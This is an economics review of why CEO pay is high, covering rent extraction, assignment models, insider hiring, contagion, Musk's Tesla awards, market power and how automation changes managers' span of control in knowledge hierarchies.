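Bebchuk and Fried think the fear of outrage does more to limit pay. Criticism from investors and the press can damage the reputations of directors and managers. They cite Thomas and Martin, who studied firms where shareholders had proposed resolutions criticising executive pay. CEOs' annual pay at these firms fell by $2.7 million over the next two years.

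Outrage depends on what outsiders notice, so CEOs benefit from pay that is hard to see. Bebchuk and Fried call this camouflage. More than three quarters of the 1,500 largest American firms lent money to their executives until Congress banned such loans in 2002. The telecoms company WorldCom lent its CEO, Bernard Ebbers, over $400 million at 2.15 per cent interest when he would have paid more than 5 per cent elsewhere. On the full amount, the lower rate was worth over $11 million a year, but the company's pay tables included none of it. The tables also left out the value of most benefits executives received after retirement.

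If this account is right, CEOs with more power over their boards should earn more, and several studies that Bebchuk and Fried cite found that they do. CEOs who also chaired the board earned 20 to 40 per cent more than those who did not. Where the largest outside shareholder owned twice as much of the firm, the CEO's non-salary pay was 12 to 14 per cent lower. These are correlations, and a board might offer an exceptional CEO both the chair and higher pay.

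Borokhovich, Brunarski and Parrino studied 129 firms that adopted takeover defences between 1979 and 1987. They found that the firms' CEOs already earned more than the market rate, and that the excess grew significantly after the defences were adopted. Talent is a less convincing explanation for this increase, because the defences made the CEOs' jobs safer, which should have lowered the pay they needed.

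### Pay for luck

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that CEO pay rose when profits rose for reasons outside CEOs' control, such as changes in oil prices and exchange rates. Stock options also reward luck, because they gain value when the whole market rises. A firm can avoid this by tying the exercise price to an index of its industry, but in 2001 only about 5 per cent of the 250 largest American firms used any option plan that reduced such windfalls.

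Bebchuk and Fried see this as rent extraction, because paying for luck costs shareholders money without giving the CEO a reason to work harder. In the assignment model, there is another explanation: a higher oil price makes oil companies more valuable, so a good manager is worth more to each of them and they should all bid more. That could justify higher pay in new contracts, but not windfalls on options the CEO already holds.

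Bertrand and Mullainathan found that CEOs received more pay for luck, meaning pay rises caused by events outside their control, at firms where no outside shareholder owned at least 5 per cent. Weak supervision easily explains this difference. The assignment model does not predict it, because competition for CEOs should raise pay whoever owns the company.

Habit may account for some of the rest. Schoar, in *Management, CEO-pay, and inequality*, cites Shue and Townsend's finding that firms often grant a CEO the same number of options as the year before, which raises pay automatically when the share price has risen. Schoar's slides also list evidence of manipulation. Yermack found that CEOs tended to receive options shortly before good news, and Heron and Lie studied backdating, in which a firm falsely dates a grant to an earlier day when the share price was lower.

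### How much bad governance adds to pay

Gabaix and Landier added a corporate governance index to their regressions of pay on firm size. The index, by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, measures how far a firm's rules restrict shareholders' rights and obstruct takeovers. A two-standard-deviation fall in the quality of governance went with 11.4 per cent higher pay, which is small compared with the sixfold rise in CEO pay between 1980 and 2003. If rent extraction explained the whole rise, the average CEO would be "stealing" about 80 per cent of his or her pay, which Gabaix and Landier find implausible.

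They acknowledge that the index is a noisy measure, which makes the estimated effect too small. But random noise alone probably does not hide a very large effect. Even if three quarters of the variation in the index were noise, a two-standard-deviation fall in true governance would go with about 23 per cent higher pay.

Other problems could matter more. A firm can have few takeover defences and still have directors who depend on the CEO. The pay data come from company tables, so they leave out much of the hidden pay. Comparing firms also cannot reveal overpayment common to all of them. If badly governed firms overpay and well-governed firms must match them to keep their managers, the gap between the two groups will be small even though pay is too high everywhere. The 11.4 per cent is therefore better evidence about differences between firms than about the general level of pay.

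Gabaix and Landier also argue that a simple theory of rent extraction roughly matches the growth in CEO pay but not the differences in pay between firms. If every CEO took a fixed share of the firm's cash flow, pay would keep pace with the growth of all firms, roughly as it did in the decades after 1980. But pay would also be proportional to size across firms in the same year, and it actually rises far more slowly than size. When they wrote, nobody had produced a model of rent extraction that fitted both facts.

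Such a model may be possible if outrage depends on comparisons, so that a CEO who earns far more than others at similar firms attracts attention but a raise that every CEO gets does not. Bebchuk and Fried argue that the stock market boom of the 1990s gave boards a convenient justification for raising pay and made shareholders less inclined to object. On this view too, pay should rise and fall with share prices, so that pattern cannot settle the dispute. Gabaix and Landier tested more specifically whether badly governed firms raised pay more than others after strong share returns. They found no significant effect, although they had to rely on the same noisy index.

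### Paying CEOs for risk

CEOs may also earn more because boards have made their pay riskier. From the late 1980s boards relied more on shares and options to motivate CEOs. A cautious manager wants extra pay to accept that risk or a higher chance of dismissal.

*The Effect of Risk on the CEO Market* (Edmans and Gabaix, 2011) added risk to the assignment model. In the resulting model, a riskier firm has to pay more than a safer one for a manager of the same talent. The extra cost is greatest for the best managers, because the compensation they need for risk grows in proportion to their pay. Risky firms therefore hire less talented CEOs, and a smaller, safer firm may have a better CEO than a larger, riskier one.

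In this model, a rise in risk at every firm has no effect on pay. CEOs are worse off, but boards do not have to offer more to keep them because other jobs have become riskier too. This contradicts Hermalin's argument that stricter boards have raised CEO pay over time by demanding more effort and making dismissal more likely. Edmans and Gabaix cite Peters and Wagner, who found that the effect of dismissal risk on pay was eight times as large across firms as over time.

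The result changes if CEOs can leave for other kinds of work. Edmans and Gabaix extend the model to include jobs such as consulting or starting a company. If being a CEO becomes harder or riskier while these jobs stay the same, firms have to raise pay, and the raise is larger when there are more such jobs. American executives have such alternatives, so risk may explain some of the growth in CEO pay, but Edmans and Gabaix do not estimate how much.

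They estimate that assigning CEOs at random to the 500 largest firms in their data would cost at least about $16 billion a year, roughly three times those CEOs' total pay. By this estimate, a board that never overpays can still cost its shareholders a lot of money by hiring the wrong CEO.

### Boards that hire people they know

Rival bids can set pay only if boards are willing to hire each other's managers. Jenter and Cziraki, who found that boards mostly appoint insiders, recorded where every new S&P 500 CEO appointed between 1993 and 2012 came from.

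| Background of new CEO | Share of appointments |
|---|---|
| Promoted from within the firm | 72% |
| Former executive, or current or former director | 8% |
| Outsider who had worked with one of the directors | 10% |
| Other outsider | 9% |

Executives promoted from within had spent an average of almost 17 years at the firm. Among those hired from outside, 53 per cent had worked with a director before, compared with 13 per cent of a matched group of other possible candidates.

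The largest firms hired outsiders least often. In the top fifth by value, 91 per cent of new CEOs were insiders, against 75 per cent in the bottom fifth. Under the assignment model, one would expect the opposite, because a large firm gains most from searching the whole market for the best manager. When firms hired away another company's CEO, that company was typically a quarter to a third of the hiring firm's size.

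Jenter and Cziraki think that insiders have knowledge that is useful only at their own firm, and that boards can more accurately judge people they know. If differences in talent are as small as the 0.016 per cent in Gabaix and Landier's calibration, an insider's knowledge only has to be worth slightly more than that to outweigh them. If knowledge of the firm matters more than general talent, competition for general talent has less influence on pay.

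In the three-firm example, manager B ran the $50 billion firm and had to earn between $7.5 million and $10 million. Suppose B's knowledge of that firm is worth another $8 million there and nothing elsewhere. The smallest firm would still offer at most $7.5 million, so B's minimum stays the same. But the $50 billion firm would now pay B up to $18 million before it preferred C. The range grows from $2.5 million to $10.5 million, and bargaining decides where B's pay falls within it.

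A CEO with friends on the board will probably do well in that bargaining. Shareholders would be no worse off paying B $18 million than hiring C, but they might have kept B for less than half that. Rent extraction is therefore hard to define as well as to measure, because there is no single competitive wage to compare with B's pay.

Jenter and Cziraki suggest that CEO pay may have risen since the 1970s because knowledge of a particular firm became more valuable as firms grew, or because CEOs captured more of that value. Murphy and Zabojnik, and separately Frydman, argued instead that firms increasingly wanted general skills, which made it easier for managers to move and so improved their outside offers. Murphy and Zabojnik found that outsiders made up 15 per cent of new CEOs in the 1970s, 17 per cent in the 1980s and 26.5 per cent in the 1990s.

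That trend seems to have stopped. Jenter and Cziraki find that outsiders made up 28 per cent of new CEOs from 1993 to 2012, with no rise over the period. They use a similar definition, which counts former executives and directors as outsiders. The timing fits the general-skills explanation fairly well, because median CEO pay in the S&P 500 also barely moved between 2001 and 2014. Still, most new CEOs were insiders even at the peak.

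CEOs can move between firms rarely even when competition for them is strong, because a board may raise its CEO's pay to prevent a move. But CEOs hired from outside earned only about $1.5 million more in their first full year than those promoted from within. Jenter and Cziraki consider this difference too small to explain why large firms would turn down a much better outsider.

Boards' preference for people they know may not always benefit shareholders. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* describes research on outside CEOs who had worked with a director before. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, their firms gave shareholders no better returns than firms that hired outsiders without such connections. Connected CEOs had an advantage in continental Europe, where companies disclose less about their executives. American boards may therefore learn little from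 knowing a candidate that they could not find in public records.

### How overpayment spreads

In a competitive market, a few firms that pay too much can raise pay at all the others. Gabaix and Landier call this contagion. Suppose that a fraction f of firms want to pay their CEOs m times the average for firms of their size. The market pay of every CEO is then multiplied by

[f × ((1 − f)m / (1 − mf))^(1/(αγ−β)) + 1 − f]^(αγ)

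With their usual values (α and γ equal to 1, and β equal to 2/3), this simplifies to

f × ((1 − f)m / (1 − mf))³ + 1 − f

If a tenth of firms want to pay double, f is 0.1, m is 2 and the part in the outer brackets is 2.25. These firms must pay 2.25 times as much as an ordinary firm of their size, not just twice as much, because their own high pay raises the average they are trying to double. Because pay rises only with the cube root of firm size, they have to bid like firms 2.25³, or 11.4, times as large. Pay for a given manager roughly doubles, as it would if a tenth of all firms had grown more than elevenfold.

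If a tenth of firms want to pay half the average, pay falls by only 9 per cent. Even if these firms stopped bidding for good managers altogether, they would remove only a tenth of the demand and lower pay by 10 per cent. Aggressive bidders face no such limit on how far they can push pay up.

The table shows what happens to pay at different firms, as a multiple of what it was before.

| | A tenth of firms want to pay double | A tenth of firms want to pay half |
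|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm that keeps its CEO | 2.04 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary firm after managers have moved | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Firm in the unusual tenth | 3.6 | 0.45 |

An ordinary firm can limit the increase to 61 per cent by accepting a less able CEO, but it cannot avoid paying more.

The doubling assumes that the size elasticity of pay is one third. If it is 0.45, as Edmans and colleagues estimated, pay rises by about 51 per cent. The formula also assumes that the high-paying firms compete for other firms' managers. A board that overpays its present CEO out of loyalty makes no offers to anyone else, so other boards don't have to match its pay, though they may choose to copy it.

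Pay increases can spread between firms even when boards govern well. If hedge funds and other investment firms start hiring from the same pool of managers, and their demand is half as large as that of ordinary companies, pay for a given manager rises by 50 per cent. One board's mistakes can also raise pay at other firms. Some boards in the 1990s seem to have treated options as nearly free because granting them required no cash and created no accounting charge. If all other boards believed that a dollar of pay cost them only 50 cents, a board that knew better would have to double its CEO's pay to keep them.

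Gabaix and Landier suggest that contagion could account for about half of the rise in pay after 1980. Firms' earnings grew only 2.5-fold between 1980 and 2003, so if earnings are the right measure of size, something else must have more than doubled pay. But they did not test whether contagion was the cause, and wrote that its rise was "so far unmeasured".

Evidence suggests that boards copy each other. Bebchuk and Fried cite a study of 100 large companies by Bizjak, Lemmon and Naveen, in which most boards compared their CEO's pay with pay at similar firms and set it at or above the group's median. Consultants often supply the comparisons, and they have reason to favour the CEO because the department that hires them usually reports to the CEO. If the lower-paying firms only moved up to the median, the median would not change, so pay keeps rising for everyone only when many boards aim above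 it.

This shows how overpayment could spread but not how much it does. A test would need an event that raised pay at some firms for reasons that did not apply to their rivals, and a state law that protects managers from takeovers might be one. If pay then also rose at competing firms in other states, contagion would be a likely cause.

### Musk's awards at Tesla

Elon Musk's pay at the carmaker Tesla is hard to explain with any of these theories. *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2018 Tesla granted Musk options on 1 per cent of its shares for each of twelve sets of targets, and that he had met them all by early 2023. A Delaware court cancelled the award in 2024. While the appeal was pending, Tesla's board gave Musk an interim award of 96 million shares, which Boardroom Alpha's *CEO Pay* (2025) describes as a bridge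 in case he lost the options.

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a much larger award of about 424 million shares, roughly 12 per cent of the company (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2025). It could be worth about $1 trillion if Musk meets every target. Tesla's market value was just over $1 trillion when its chair, Robyn Denholm, explained the plan in an interview that Tesla filed with the regulator. The market value targets start at $2 trillion and end at $8.5 trillion, and Musk must also meet operating targets such as delivering 20 million vehicles.

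The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, values Musk's 2025 awards at $158.3 billion. That is 14 times the combined pay of all other S&P 500 CEOs, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Including Elon Musk, average S&P 500 CEO pay explodes to $340.1 million* (2026). The next table gives the federation's 2025 averages, as reported in Reuters' *S&P 500 CEO pay jumps to record as Musk-inspired compensation plans spread* (2026).

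| | Without Musk's Tesla pay | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean S&P 500 CEO pay | $22.8 million | $340.1 million |
| Mean ratio of CEO pay to worker pay | 312 to 1 | 5,387 to 1 |

The Associated Press used a figure of $132.3 billion for Musk's grant, according to a summary by Particle News. This is $26 billion less than the larger figure, and Electrek values the interim award at $26 billion, so the smaller figure probably covers only the long-term award.

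Gabaix and Landier's formula predicts far less pay than Tesla's long-term award. Tesla was worth about 20 times as much as the 250th largest company, which Zipf's law implies was worth about $51 billion. If that company pays the S&P 500 median of $17.7 million, the formula predicts that Tesla would pay about $48 million a year. Spread over ten years, the award comes to about $13 billion a year, or some 275 times as much. Gabaix and Landier say their theory describes typical pay and that rent extraction is likely to matter most for the outliers.

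The underlying assignment model does allow very high pay for someone with no close substitute. If nobody else could do for Tesla what Musk does, the range of pay left to bargaining could be enormous. Pay in the upper part of that range would include a large scarcity rent, which is the amount someone earns above what they could get elsewhere because few others have their skill.

The long-term award was worth about 13 per cent of Tesla's market value, so shareholders would break even if Tesla were worth 13 per cent less under the next best CEO. An effect of this size is possible. Shares fell by at least that much after a tenth of the sudden CEO deaths that Jenter and colleagues studied, though most of those firms were tiny compared with Tesla. Spread over ten years, a 13 per cent difference in value would be about 80 times the annual gap between the best CEO and the 250th best in Gabaix and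 Landier's calibration.

Even if Musk is worth that much to Tesla, its board may not have needed to offer him the award. In a letter to shareholders, Tesla (2025) presented the vote as a choice about whether to keep and motivate Musk. No other company is likely to offer him a comparable sum, but he also runs the rocket company SpaceX and could spend more of his time there. However, he was already Tesla's largest shareholder. If Tesla's value rose from $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion, each 1 per cent of the company he owned would gain about $75 billion, so he had a strong incentive even without the award.

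Bebchuk and Fried's description of weak boards seems to fit Tesla well. SHARE (2025), which urged shareholders to vote against the award, argued that most of the directors had close ties to Musk. The Delaware trial court had found that Musk controlled Tesla as a shareholder and had failed to show that the 2018 award was fair (O'Connell, *Current Month (December 2025)*, 2025). In December 2025 the state's Supreme Court restored the award because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy. It left open whether the award was fair (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award*, 2025).

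The rest of Bebchuk and Fried's account fits Tesla less well. Tesla campaigned publicly for the largest pay award in history instead of camouflaging it, and shareholders approved it despite the outrage it caused. Bebchuk and Fried also limit their theory to companies without a controlling shareholder, which would exclude Tesla if the trial court was right about Musk's control.

Tesla's award to Musk could partly reward luck, because its market value targets are not adjusted for a general rise in share prices. If Tesla's value grew for ten years at the S&P 500's rate from 2010 to 2024, it would reach about $3 trillion and pass three of the twelve targets. The operating targets make the award harder to earn by luck alone. According to commentary collected by Tesla, Musk must also raise the company's annual earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) to $400 billion and produce a succession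 plan to receive the full award.

Other companies made huge awards in 2025. Gioino lists $864 million for Dylan Field of the software company Figma, $821 million for Shankh Mitra of the property company Welltower and $741 million for Kaz Nejatian of the online home seller Opendoor. Fred Redmond of the AFL-CIO told Reuters that boards use Musk's pay "as a reference". Wealth Professional's *How high can CEO pay climb before shareholders push back?* reports strong opposition from some investors to the biggest awards.

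The figures for 2025 do not yet show much contagion. Mean S&P 500 CEO pay excluding Musk rose by 21 per cent, or about $4 million, but Mitra's award accounts for about $1.6 million of that. Median pay in the Associated Press study rose by only 5.9 per cent. Shareholders approved Musk's award late in the year, so its influence may still grow. But one extreme award leaves the median of similar firms almost unchanged, so a board that aims for that median has no reason to respond. Musk's award also does not give other CEOs a better outside offer, because Tesla would not pay anyone else that much.

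## What makes a firm large under one manager

The assignment model matches managers to firms whose sizes are already set. Gabaix and Landier assume that those sizes come from years of random growth, regardless of who was in charge. This assumption is good enough for explaining who runs which firm in a given year, but poor for studying automation, because software that answers employees' questions or does their jobs changes how large a firm one person can run.

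The largest firms also pull further ahead of the rest as a country develops, until firm sizes approach Zipf's law, according to research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026). In Gabaix and Landier's formula, this would make pay rise more steeply with size. If α rose from 0.9 to 1 while γ stayed at 1 and β at 2/3, the size elasticity of pay would rise from 0.26 to 0.33.

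### Managers who attract capital and labour

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, started from the assumption that people differ in managerial talent. Some become managers and the rest become employees. The market divides capital and labour among the managers, and the most talented managers get the most of both.

Gabaix and Landier give a short version with capital only. A manager of talent T who uses capital K produces

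T × K^a

where a is between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar of capital adds less than the one before. Capital costs r per dollar, and the manager keeps whatever is left after paying for it. The manager earns most by choosing

K = (a × T / r)^(1/(1−a))

At that point capital costs a fraction a of output, and the manager keeps the remaining fraction, 1 − a. This fraction is the same for every manager, so pay is proportional to firm size.

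The model produces a strong superstar effect without any bidding for a fixed set of jobs. If a is 0.9, a manager with 10 per cent more talent runs a firm 2.6 times as large and earns 2.6 times as much. But actual pay rises far less than in proportion to firm size, a pattern known as Roberts's law.

The simple version also needs much larger differences in talent than the assignment model does. CEO pay at the 500 largest American firms was about 0.5 per cent of earnings between 1992 and 2003. If that is the manager's share, a is 0.995. For the largest firm to be 250 times the size of the 250th, as Zipf's law implies, its manager must then be about 2.8 per cent more productive than the 250th firm's manager would be with the same capital. Gabaix and Landier, using the assignment model, estimated a difference of 0.016 per cent. The figures differ so much because differences in talent account for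 all differences in size in Lucas's theory, whereas in the assignment model the largest firm would be very large whoever managed it.

Rosen, whose work on superstars inspired the assignment model of CEO pay, also examined the chain of command in *Authority, Control and the Distribution of Earnings* (1982). He argued that a talented person at the top raises output by more than the difference in ability alone, because good decisions affect everyone further down. Suppose a CEO directs ten division heads, who each direct ten employees. If a better CEO makes each of those 100 employees 1 per cent more productive, the gain equals the output of one employee. If each employee instead managed ten others, the same improvement among the 1,000 people at the bottom would equal the output of ten.

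The best managers therefore control disproportionately large firms, and both firm size and pay are more unequal than ability. Gabaix and Landier note that Rosen's model can produce any size elasticity of pay, so the model is compatible with Roberts's law but does not explain why the exponent is near one third.

### Teams that pass problems up

A theory of automation also needs to specify how managers spend their time. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) describes firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which workers solve the easy problems and pass the hard ones to someone who knows more. *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2004) sets out a simple version.

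Each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a share x of the problems that come up. It is hard to tell in advance who knows the answer, so workers first try a problem themselves and ask the manager if they fail. Each question takes a fraction h of the manager's time, even if the manager cannot answer it. A team of n workers asks n × (1 − x) questions, which take up h × n × (1 − x) of the manager's time. Since this cannot exceed 1, the largest possible team is

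n = 1 / (h × (1 − x))

A manager's span of control is the number of workers one manager can direct. If each worker faces one problem per period, and helping with a problem takes a fifth of the manager's time (h = 0.2), the manager can direct ten workers who solve half of their problems themselves, or 25 who solve 80 per cent.

| Share of problems workers solve | Span if h = 0.2 | Span if h = 0.1 |
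|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 50 | 100 |

Quicker communication (a lower h) and more capable workers (a higher x) both widen a manager's span. Equal gains in x widen it by more as x rises, because the span is inversely proportional to the share of problems workers cannot solve. If workers go from solving 80 per cent of problems to 90 per cent, that share halves and the team doubles in size.

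The manager keeps what the team produces minus its wages. If each solved problem is worth 1, a manager who can solve a share m of problems and directs n workers at a wage of w earns n × (m − w). Suppose a team has ten workers and the wage is 0.6. A manager who solves 90 per cent of problems earns 3, and one who solves 95 per cent earns 3.5. If h then falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and wages stay the same, each manager can direct 20 workers. They now earn 6 and 7, so the gap between them doubles even though their skills haven't changed. Span has the same role here as firm size in the assignment model, except that it depends on technology and on the workers.

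The best managers also get the best workers. A manager who can solve nearly every problem gains the most from a large team, but can run one only if its members seldom ask for help.

In practice wages would change, because managers with time to spare compete for people to direct. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg simulated an economy where hard problems are rarer than easy ones and h falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

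| Ratio of pay | h = 0.8 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-paid to worst-paid manager | 1.25 | 5.04 |
| Best-paid to worst-paid worker | 3.13 | 1.23 |
| Best-paid manager to worst-paid worker | 6.25 | 6.3 |

These ratios imply that the best-paid manager's pay at least quadruples, since it rises from 1.25 to 5.04 times the worst-paid manager's pay, which does not fall. The worst-paid manager always earns what he or she would earn working alone, and that amount does not fall, because fewer managers are needed and those who remain know more.

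The worst-paid worker's pay also roughly quadruples, so the ratio in the last row hardly changes. A worker who can solve no problems takes up 80 per cent of a manager's time before the change and 20 per cent after it, so managers will pay far more for that worker's production time. The smallest gains go to people in the middle, who know too much to benefit from quicker advice but too little to lead a large team. Quicker communication can therefore raise top pay a great deal without much change in the ratio of top pay to bottom pay.

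The simulation is far from a model of large companies, because it allows only one layer of managers and its largest team has 28 employees. But the limit on managers' time answers an objection to the assignment model, which has to assume that firms never merge to share the best CEO. In a knowledge hierarchy, a manager who ran two merged firms would get twice as many questions and wouldn't have time to answer the extra ones.

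Some technologies help workers find answers for themselves instead of making it easier to ask. In the 2006 model, where people choose how much to learn, such technology has the opposite effect on wage inequality to cheaper communication. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* tested the distinction with data on firms in the United States and seven European countries. Software that gives plant managers data about the business, or helps production workers with design and manufacturing, went with more independence for its users and wider spans of control. Data networks went with less independence, as one would expect if asking the boss had become cheaper. The results held up when the researchers used differences in telecoms prices between countries, which individual firms do not control. So the effect of a new tool on managers depends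 partly on whether it answers questions or only passes them on. (Suh (2023), in *Machines and Superstars*, adds machines to the same kind of hierarchy.)

### Which jobs pay more at larger firms

Besides answering questions, a CEO makes decisions for the whole firm. A decision to enter a new market, for example, affects every employee at once and takes no longer at a large firm than at a small one. Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Chen (2024), in *Which Jobs Scale and Why?*, call a task scalable if it is worth more at a larger firm. Most jobs include both scalable and unscalable tasks. A CEO may set corporate strategy but also redecorate the office, and a doctor may write a guide for trainees but also treat a single patient.

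One study used records from the payroll company ADP, covering about 15 million American employees a year at 168,371 firms between 2017 and 2023. After adjusting for year, industry and occupation, the typical worker earned 8.6 per cent more at a firm with twice the payroll, an elasticity of about 0.12, which is roughly a third of the usual estimate for CEOs. For the best-paid person in each occupation at each firm, the difference was 16.9 per cent. Some of this extra difference may arise simply because a larger firm employs more people in each occupation, and the best of fifty accountants, for example, will usually be better than the best of five.

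Pay rose most with firm size in jobs that involved managing, making decisions or abstract thinking, and least in routine and manual jobs. The pattern also held for the same person over time, so it does not arise only because large firms hire more able people. Size was measured by payroll, so a firm that pays everyone more counts as larger. This could exaggerate the 8.6 per cent, but it does not easily explain why managers' pay rises more with firm size than manual workers' pay does.

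The researchers considered three reasons why work might be worth more at a larger firm:

- A new idea can be used throughout the firm. Pay should then rise especially fast with firm size for scientists, engineers and creative workers, but their results were close to average. A small firm can sell a patent to a large one, so an inventor does not have to work for a large firm to be worth a lot.
- One weak link can ruin a complex product, as a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Large firms would then pay extra for reliable people in every job, not mainly for managers.
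- One person can direct or help more colleagues. This fits the results best, though Benzell and colleagues do not rule out the other two.

At firms that had hired many IT workers, pay rose more steeply with firm size for the best-paid employees and those in abstract jobs, and less steeply for routine and manual workers. The span formula predicts this if computers let managers reach more people. But it may also be that firms with complicated businesses need both more IT staff and better managers.

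If large firms reward managerial work most, their growth should widen pay gaps. The largest 0.1 per cent of American corporations made about 40 per cent of all corporate sales in 1960 and now make over 60 per cent. But earlier research that the paper cites found that the average pay advantage of working for a large firm shrank between 1978 and 2013, while inequality inside the largest firms grew. The benefit of working for a large firm seems to have shifted from the average employee towards those at the top.

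### Paying managers for market power

A better manager can make a firm more profitable without making it much larger. *Manager Pay Inequality and Market Power* (Bao, De Loecker and Eeckhout, 2026) adds this possibility to the assignment model. In its version, a better manager makes the firm more productive, which lowers the cost of each unit. In a market with many similar competitors, the firm has to pass most of the saving on to customers and gains mainly by selling more. A firm with few serious rivals can keep more of the saving by raising its markup, which is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit.

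The markup depends on the firm's share of its market. In their model it equals

1 / (1 − s/θ − (1 − s)/η)

where s is the market share, η (eta) measures how readily customers switch between rival products, and θ (theta) how readily they switch to something else entirely. With the values that Bao and colleagues use (5.75 and 1.2), the formula gives these markups:

| Market share | Markup |
|---|---|
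| Close to 0 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 3.0 |
| 100% | 6.0 |

Profit before the manager's pay is (markup − 1) × spending on inputs. A better manager can raise the markup, the spending, or both. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on inputs and has a markup of 1.5, for a profit of $50 million. A better manager would raise the markup to 1.52 and spending to $101 million. The higher markup adds $2 million and the larger scale adds $0.5 million, so about four fifths of the gain comes from market power. Rival firms bid for the manager according to the whole gain at their own businesses, so pay reflects both parts.

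A better manager mostly helps a small firm grow. A dominant firm would have to cut prices a lot to win more customers, so with a better manager it mostly raises its markup and may even cut its workforce.

Bao and colleagues estimated the model separately for each year from 1994 to 2019, using data on listed American firms outside finance and property. On average, market power accounted for 45.2 per cent of the CEO pay that the model predicts, and firm size for the rest. Market power's share rose from 36.7 per cent in 1994 to 48.9 per cent in 2019, and market power accounted for 55.6 per cent of the growth in predicted pay. In 2019, its share was close to zero for the lowest-paid CEOs and 80.3 per cent for the highest-paid. Moving to a firm with a low markup would cut the top CEO's pay from $80 million to $16 million, and the median CEO's from $5 million to $2.5 million.

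The model accounts for only 65.6 per cent of actual average pay, so market power explains about 30 per cent of what CEOs earned. The model reproduces 86.4 per cent of the rise in average pay. Bao and colleagues treat this as a test of the model because they did not fit it to the distribution of pay. But they did fit it to the ratio of pay to sales and to how that ratio changes with sales, which makes the test easier to pass.

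Some direct evidence also comes from CEOs who changed firms. Among them, a 1 per cent higher markup went with 0.35 to 0.71 per cent higher pay at a given firm size. But pay, markups and size all affect each other, which is why the paper uses a model. Markups are also hard to measure, and economists disagree about how to do it. With a different assumption about how firms compete, market power's share of pay rises from 26.8 per cent in 1994 to 56.9 per cent in 2019, so the upward trend is more certain than the level in any one year.

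Market power could also help explain why American CEO pay stayed flat for decades after the war. Average markups began to rise around 1980, soon after pay did, though the two trends could again be unrelated.

The split between market power and size also depends on how size is measured. *Manager pay in the digital age* (2022), by the same economists, argues that Apple paid its CEO, Tim Cook, nearly $100 million because it dominated its market, not because it was large, and points out that it had far fewer employees than Walmart or Amazon. But Apple is one of the world's largest companies by market value, which includes the profits investors expect from market power, so Gabaix and Landier's theory also predicts high pay there. The new model therefore largely keeps the link between pay and firm size, but divides it according to where the firm's value comes from.

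A rise in how much managerial ability contributes to productivity had the largest effect on pay, and alone would have produced 73 per cent of the growth in the model. (The data cannot show whether ability came to matter more or managers became more able.) The estimated number of firms in a typical market fell from 4.4 to 3.2, but this change alone had almost no effect on average pay, so the result does not mean that weaker competition caused half of the growth. Market power instead determined how much of the extra productivity firms kept as profit, and so how much they would pay managers for it.

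### Whether competitive pay is efficient

Gabaix and Landier describe the rise in CEO pay as an efficient response to the growth of firms. In the assignment model, a CEO's pay equals what the economy would lose without that person. With market power, the two are no longer equal, even if boards never overpay, because a firm pays for what a manager adds to its own profit, and some of that profit comes at the expense of rivals and customers. Bao and colleagues compare this to the rent extraction that Bebchuk and Fried describe, except that here the manager's and shareholders' interests align.

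The manager in the model lowers costs, which frees labour for other uses whether or not customers get a lower price. Market power changes who receives the benefit and also leads firms to produce too little. The decomposition explains how managers earn their pay but doesn't measure how much of it exceeds their value to society, so it would be wrong to conclude that 45 per cent of CEO pay is waste.

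In the model, assigning managers to firms at random would have lowered total output by 2.4 per cent in 1994 and 14.2 per cent in 2019. The matching that the market produces still may not be the best one, because firms ignore the harm they do to competitors when they hire a strong manager.

Making every manager twice as able would have raised output by only 0.028 per cent in 2019. This is partly because no firm gains an advantage over its rivals when all firms improve together. It is also because, in the estimated model, good firms and good managers depend on each other. A strong firm that already has an excellent manager gains almost nothing from a better one, but a weak manager can do it great damage. The 14.2 per cent loss comes from mismatches such as a very poor manager at a leading firm. These hardly ever occur in practice, so the figure depends heavily on the form of the equation that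 Bao and colleagues chose.

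## Automating workers' tasks and managers' tasks in models of teams

In a knowledge hierarchy, workers pass the problems they cannot solve to a manager, whose time limits the size of the team. Machines can work for the workers, compete with them, or replace the manager who answers their questions. Managers gain most when machines compete with workers.

### Machines below, beside and above the workers

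Suh models all three cases. In the model, each person or machine can solve problems up to a certain difficulty, and Suh works out how pay changes as machines become able to solve harder problems.

If machines can solve only easy problems, a firm has three layers, with machines at the bottom, workers running them in the middle and managers at the top. Suppose each machine faces one problem, each question takes a tenth of a person's time, and machines can solve 50 per cent of problems and workers 90 per cent. A worker can then run 20 machines, which pass up ten problems. A manager can oversee five workers running 100 machines, because the machines and workers together solve all but ten of the problems.

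Suppose the machines improve and can solve 80 per cent of problems. Each worker can run 50 machines, so two workers can run all 100. The manager still can't oversee more than 100, because the same problems are still too hard for the workers. Each worker is therefore more valuable, but the manager can't oversee any more machines than before. In Suh's model, this raises workers' pay more than managers' pay, and the best managers can earn less because their workers cost more.

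More capable machines work in the same layer as the workers, directly under a manager. A manager whose workers solve 90 per cent of their problems can direct 100 of them, but could direct 200 machines that solve 95 per cent. Doubling the team doubles the value of any advantage in the manager's own ability. The best managers get the best machines, for the same reason that they get the best workers, so their pay rises most. Workers generally lose, because the better managers move to directing machines and a worker produces less under a manager who can solve fewer problems.

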